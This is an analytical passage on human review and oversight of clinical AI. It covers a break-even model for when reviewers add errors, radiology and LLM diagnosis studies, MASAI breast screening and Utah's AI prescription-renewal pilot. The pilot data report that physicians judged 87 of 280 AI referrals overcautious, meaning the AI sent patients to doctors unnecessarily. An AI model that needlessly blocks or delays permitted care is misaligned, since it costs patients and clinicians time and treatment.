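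*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of about nine uses. The study did not measure monitoring, and the 79% from the year before does not show how many hospitals check their AI scribes or drafted messages. Those are harder to monitor than a risk score, because software can compare a score with the patient's outcome, but someone has to read a note to find out what it left out. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from companies other than their records vendor, so many monitoring teams also depend on another company to tell them about changes.

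There is less evidence from the United Kingdom. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a readiness checklist for NHS organisations and applies it retrospectively to two AI deployments. When the tools went into use, preparations for monitoring and stopping them were less complete than those for data protection and procurement. Two deployments are too few to represent the NHS, and the researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would give the same scores.

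More alarmingly, the physician Yusuf Yesil writes in a short article, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026), that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. The article does not name the review, so the claim remains unverified. What the studies reported may also differ from what the hospitals did. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, up to about 22% of all deployments could have such a mechanism.

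Yesil's headline, that oversight ends at deployment, therefore goes further than the evidence he describes. But his figure and the American survey could both be right. A hospital whose IT department checks a model's accuracy once a year would count among the 79%, even if the radiologists who use the model had no formal way to report its errors or learn what the check found. A future survey could distinguish such checks from oversight that involves clinicians by asking when each hospital last checked each tool, whether clinicians took part, and what the hospital changed as a result.

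## When does human review make results worse?

A hospital that checks its AI tool's outputs against confirmed diagnoses can also find out whether its reviewers make those outputs more or less accurate. Reviewers correct some wrong outputs, but they also change some right ones to wrong ones. If the tool is accurate enough, they introduce more errors than they correct, and patients would get fewer errors from the tool alone.

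### The break-even error rate

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she spoils. On average, review removes e × d errors per case and adds (1 − e) × f. It therefore reduces errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

which is the same as saying that e must exceed f ÷ (d + f).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 65% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of right ones. In 10,000 cases, she would have these effects:

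| AI's error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Corrected | Newly created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 260 | 288 | 428 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,300 | 240 | 940 |

Her break-even point is a tool error rate of about 4.4%. If the tool errs less often than that, she makes results worse even though she catches nearly two-thirds of its errors, because she has so many right outputs to spoil: 24 for every wrong one at an error rate of 4%. Halving the share of right outputs she spoils, to 1.5%, would lower the break-even point to 2.3%, whereas raising her catch rate to 80% would lower it only to 3.6%.

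A hospital can test whether review reduces errors without measuring all three rates, by counting the corrections and new errors among a department's overrides. If corrections outnumber new errors, review is reducing errors. At an error rate of 4%, the reviewer corrects 260 errors and introduces 288, so review makes results worse. The hospital still has to check accepted outputs to learn how many errors remain.

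It could also send the 548 disagreements to a second reviewer. If she restored two-thirds of the correct outputs that the first reviewer had wrongly changed, and mistakenly undid one in ten of the first reviewer's corrections, 262 errors would remain instead of 428.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues gives rough values for real physicians. Their tool was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and physicians kept their own right answer in 31 of those (34%). When the tool was right, they kept their own wrong answer in 61 of 644 decisions (9%). At these rates, the break-even point is a tool error rate of about 22%. This tool's error rate was only 12.5%, which is why the physicians with the tool did worse than the tool alone.

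### When the simple rule misleads

The rule counts every error as equally harmful. If the errors a reviewer corrects are mostly missed bleeds and the ones she creates are mostly false alarms, review can help patients even if it increases the total number of errors. The break-even point in the example falls from 4.4% to about 0.9% if a corrected error would have done five times as much harm as a new one, and rises to about 19% if the reverse is true.

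The rule also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way however often the tool is wrong. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a more accurate tool may lower her catch rate. She may also trust it more and change fewer correct outputs to wrong ones. A hospital therefore has to measure reviewers' performance at something close to the tool's real error rate.

Finally, the rule leaves out the cost of her time, and it assumes that the hospital could run the tool without review. An insurer in California can't refuse care without human review, whatever the result of the calculation.

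A reviewer who catches few errors can still improve results if she rarely spoils right outputs. Suppose a radiologist overrides the head CT tool only when an old scan shows the same bright spot. She might correct 20% of the tool's errors and spoil one right output in 1,000. Her break-even point is then a tool error rate of about 0.5%, above which her review improves results.

### Why an accurate AI did not help radiologists

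Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own readings of chest X-rays. For each abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. The 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of 140 radiologists took its data from the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

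The radiologists saw the X-ray by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient with the AI.

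The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's predictions improved results when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them worse when it was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but led to worse results for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted the data, they gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26, while an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. This mistake alone would not make radiologists less accurate on average, because moving part of the way towards the best estimate still brings them closer to it.

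The second, more damaging mistake was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, the radiologist puts this patient's probability at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction is a reason for concern because it is three times the usual rate. With the weights from the study, she would raise her estimate to 67%. But if the AI usually gives about 60% to patients who look like this one to her, 30% is lower than expected, and she should lower her estimate.

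The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. Seeing the AI's prediction increased their average error in those assessments by 4.2 percentage points. It reduced the error by 9.5 points in the 25.1% of assessments where they would move in the right direction and not too far. In the rest, where they might overshoot, it increased the error by 3.2 points. These effects nearly cancel out.

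### Should a case go to a person or to the AI?

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues compared three arrangements at each level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI. They found that a radiologist with the AI was rarely the best choice. When the AI rated an abnormality as unlikely, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone did best. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists alone did best, and seeing the prediction made their results worse.

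Under this policy, software might clear an X-ray if the AI gives a 3% probability of an abnormality, but send one with a 40% probability to a radiologist without showing her that figure. To work out how many cases the AI and radiologists should each decide, the researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and inferred from participants' choices that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed finding. For one common abnormality, they found that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If the cost of a missed finding is high enough, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. Compared with radiologists reading everything alone, the most accurate version of the policy made fewer harmful errors and saved $4.90 per patient.

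These savings depend on a narrow task. The analysis handles one abnormality at a time, so an X-ray that the AI clears of one could still show another, such as a broken rib. The reference diagnoses are specialists' opinions, and the AI is an academic model from 2019. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that software had already removed the easy cases. The two mistakes may be correctable, and the researchers calculate that correcting them would mean many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. They had shown participants 50 example predictions, which is little practice compared with months of feedback.

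### Do doctors hold language models back?

In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, while access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores. Physicians seemed to be wasting most of the model's ability, although the 16-point difference came from only three runs on six cases and had a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The GPT-4-alone result also included some skilled human help, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used it at most once before.

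The gap narrowed in later trials, including the one with trained physicians in Lahore. Everett and colleagues, who used the same cases as Goh, found no significant difference between physicians using a customised model and the model alone. Better software and training may therefore stop physicians from worsening a model's results, but neither trial showed that physicians improve on those results.

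Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predicted in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone would surpass both physicians and physicians working with AI in many cognitive tasks, and that a physician who checks its work would probably make it worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better than the person, but that the combination outperformed both when the person was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

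Much of their other evidence is not about review. In one trial, patients using an AI that adjusted their insulin by voice reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is a strong result from real patients, but the trial compared the AI with standard care, not with the same AI under a physician's supervision. Most of the comparisons came from simulations. In one, the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI, according to Medical Economics.

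The meta-analysis is more relevant, but it gives an average over many tasks and ways of working. It found that when an AI is more accurate than the person working with it, the two together are, on average, less accurate than the AI alone. That finding may not apply to a pharmacist with access to a blood test the AI never saw.

### Review everything, some cases or none?

Those who want a clinician to review every case can point out that clinical history, which the AI didn't have, helped the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. They can also argue that a hospital never knows a tool's current error rate. Suppose a tool is normally wrong 4% of the time, but a bad update raises this to 20%. In the earlier example, review adds 28 errors per 10,000 cases at the normal rate and prevents 1,060 after the update. If the faulty version runs for more than about nine days a year, reviewing every case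 prevents more errors than it adds over the year. A monitoring team that finds such faults within a day or two removes most of this advantage.

Doctors' organisations and regulators mostly favour human review. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and reject its use as an autonomous decision-maker.

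Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, argues that this kind of oversight offers "symbolic reassurance" more than protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. The Viewpoint also argues that a single reviewer, whom this model of oversight assumes to be neutral, can't detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Both are good reasons to doubt that a reviewer's signature protects patients, but they don't show that unreviewed AI would do better, since it could repeat the same unfairness on a larger scale.

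A more constructive commentary, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical way to intervene. These largely match the conditions that Gaube and colleagues give. In the break-even rule's terms, these conditions raise the catch rate, and knowledge of the system should also mean that reviewers spoil fewer correct outputs.

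Reviewing selected cases can give better results than reviewing all or none of them. Suppose the tool with a 4% error rate also reports how certain it is, and most of its errors are among its least certain outputs. With the same reviewer as before, the 10,000 cases divide like this:

| Outputs | Errors without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 least certain | 300 | 156 |
| Other 8,000 | 100 | 272 |

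If the reviewer checks only the 2,000 least certain outputs, 256 errors remain, compared with 428 if she checks everything and 400 if she checks nothing. She also does a fifth of the work and can spend longer on each case. But nobody checks the higher-certainty outputs, which contain 100 errors, and a change in patients or equipment could increase that number unnoticed. The hospital therefore has to audit a random sample of these unchecked outputs and confirm that the tool's certainty still predicts its accuracy as well as it did before.

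Cases can be selected for human review by how much harm a mistake could cause, rather than by how certain the software is. For example, an insurer could let software approve treatments but send every proposed refusal to a physician, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

The case for letting an AI act alone within limits, with audits afterwards, is strongest when delay is harmful and mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, a patient can run out of blood pressure tablets while a renewal waits for a physician's review. Audits can also make better use of clinicians' time. A pharmacist who spends an hour checking 20 randomly chosen renewals against the full records may learn more about the system than a physician who approves 200 in the same hour.

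The AMA has moved some way towards this position. In August 2026, it issued a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that does not aim to preserve every task physicians now perform, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. The central principle of its October framework for AI that performs clinical functions, Kallur reports, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". That would allow a system to gain independence for a particular function and later lose it. The AMA has also proposed billing codes for AI analyses that involve no physician at the point of care, according to the National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. Hospitals could then earn money from unreviewed analyses, which would give them a financial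 reason to drop review, whether or not doing so improves accuracy.

### Breast screening

The best large test of selective review comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues tested an alternative in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. In one group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

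Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings than standard reading and found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0). The false alarm rate was nearly the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Between screening rounds, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI group's result met the trial's standard for being no worse.

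MASAI is good evidence that a programme can reserve the second reader for high-risk examinations, provided the first reader has this kind of software. It does not show whether the first reader is needed, because a radiologist read every mammogram. To find out, researchers could look at the examinations with the lowest risk scores and count the cancers that only the radiologist found and the healthy women the radiologist recalled.

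### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions and is meant to do so without approval for each case. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

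The system asks the patient clinical questions, reviews the prescription history, and either renews the drug or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Mondaq's *Four Takeaways From The American Medical Group Association 2026 Annual Conference* (2026) lists limits of twelve months and 191 medicines, excluding controlled substances and short courses of antibiotics. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI handles later ones alone.

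The state released results for the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) gives percentages that work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
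| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 considered the referral overcautious |

These results come from an AI that needs a physician to confirm every action (level A2 on Liu's scale), so they can't show how safe it would be without that confirmation. They also measure agreement, not accuracy. If all 65 disputed renewals were real errors and physicians missed none, the error rate among renewals would be 9%, and the reviewer in the earlier example would clearly reduce it. If only one in five was a real error, the rate would be 1.8%, below her break-even point. Review would still be worthwhile if an unsafe renewal did more than about two and a half times as much harm as a needless delay, which seems likely for many drugs.

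Agreement may also be too generous a measure because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new rash, the reviewer would not have known about it either. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it.

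The threshold of 250 reviews is also weak protection against rare, serious errors. An error that affects 1 renewal in 500 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 250. The published description does not specify how low the AI's error rate must be before it acts alone. Doctronic has reported that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent care cases that the company reviewed itself.

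Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026 and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state replied that physicians were reviewing every case, which is a fair answer only for the first phase. Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board still wanted the pilot halted in July. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whom TechTarget also cites, warns that the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries, and that a vendor may later change an accepted tool without the same scrutiny.

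A cautious next step would be to let the AI act alone on the drugs with the fewest disputed renewals and the least harm from a wrong decision. Independent pharmacists would take a new history from a random sample of those patients. That would test the AI's questions as well as its conclusions.

### Supervising a system that acts alone

Someone who supervises such a system sets limits on its actions beforehand and reviews them afterwards. Setting the limits requires clinical knowledge of the particular function. For prescription renewals, the supervisor should be a physician or pharmacist who knows which drugs require regular blood tests and excludes those drugs if the system can't access the results.

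Liu proposes two documents for this purpose. An "automation scope of practice" lists what the system may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" presents the evidence from that setting for giving the system this authority, and the remaining risks. For a system that renews prescriptions, the scope of practice might list the permitted drugs, the oldest acceptable kidney test and the symptoms that require a referral. The supervisor has to understand the evidence in the safety case well enough to reject it. For example, she would need to notice that good results in urgent care are weak evidence about renewals.

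The supervisor also needs enough statistical skill, or a statistician's help, to design the same kind of audits that a monitoring team would. When the AI and a human disagree, she has to work out whether the AI is wrong, the human is wrong, or the question is one on which competent clinicians differ. Otherwise she can't tell whether bringing back case-by-case review would reduce errors or add to them.

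If the AI handles the routine renewals, the physicians who take its referrals see mostly patients with complications or missing tests. They need to be good at difficult cases but get less practice at ordinary ones, which adds to the risk of deskilling.

When something goes wrong, the supervisor has to reverse decisions that have already taken effect. Suppose an update makes the system ignore kidney tests, and she discovers this after two weeks. She needs the authority to stop the system at once, a list of everyone whose drugs it renewed, and staff who can call the patients and pharmacies. The limits she set beforehand on the size of each supply also matter a great deal, because a patient who received 30 days of tablets on the first day has 16 days left, while one who received 90 days has 76.

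An organisation can test a prospective supervisor for these abilities before giving her any authority. It could give her several weeks of old records containing a planted fault, and see whether she finds the fault, stops the right function and identifies the affected patients. The physicians in the Utah pilot judge one renewal at a time, and may be excellent at that without ever having had to do these other tasks.
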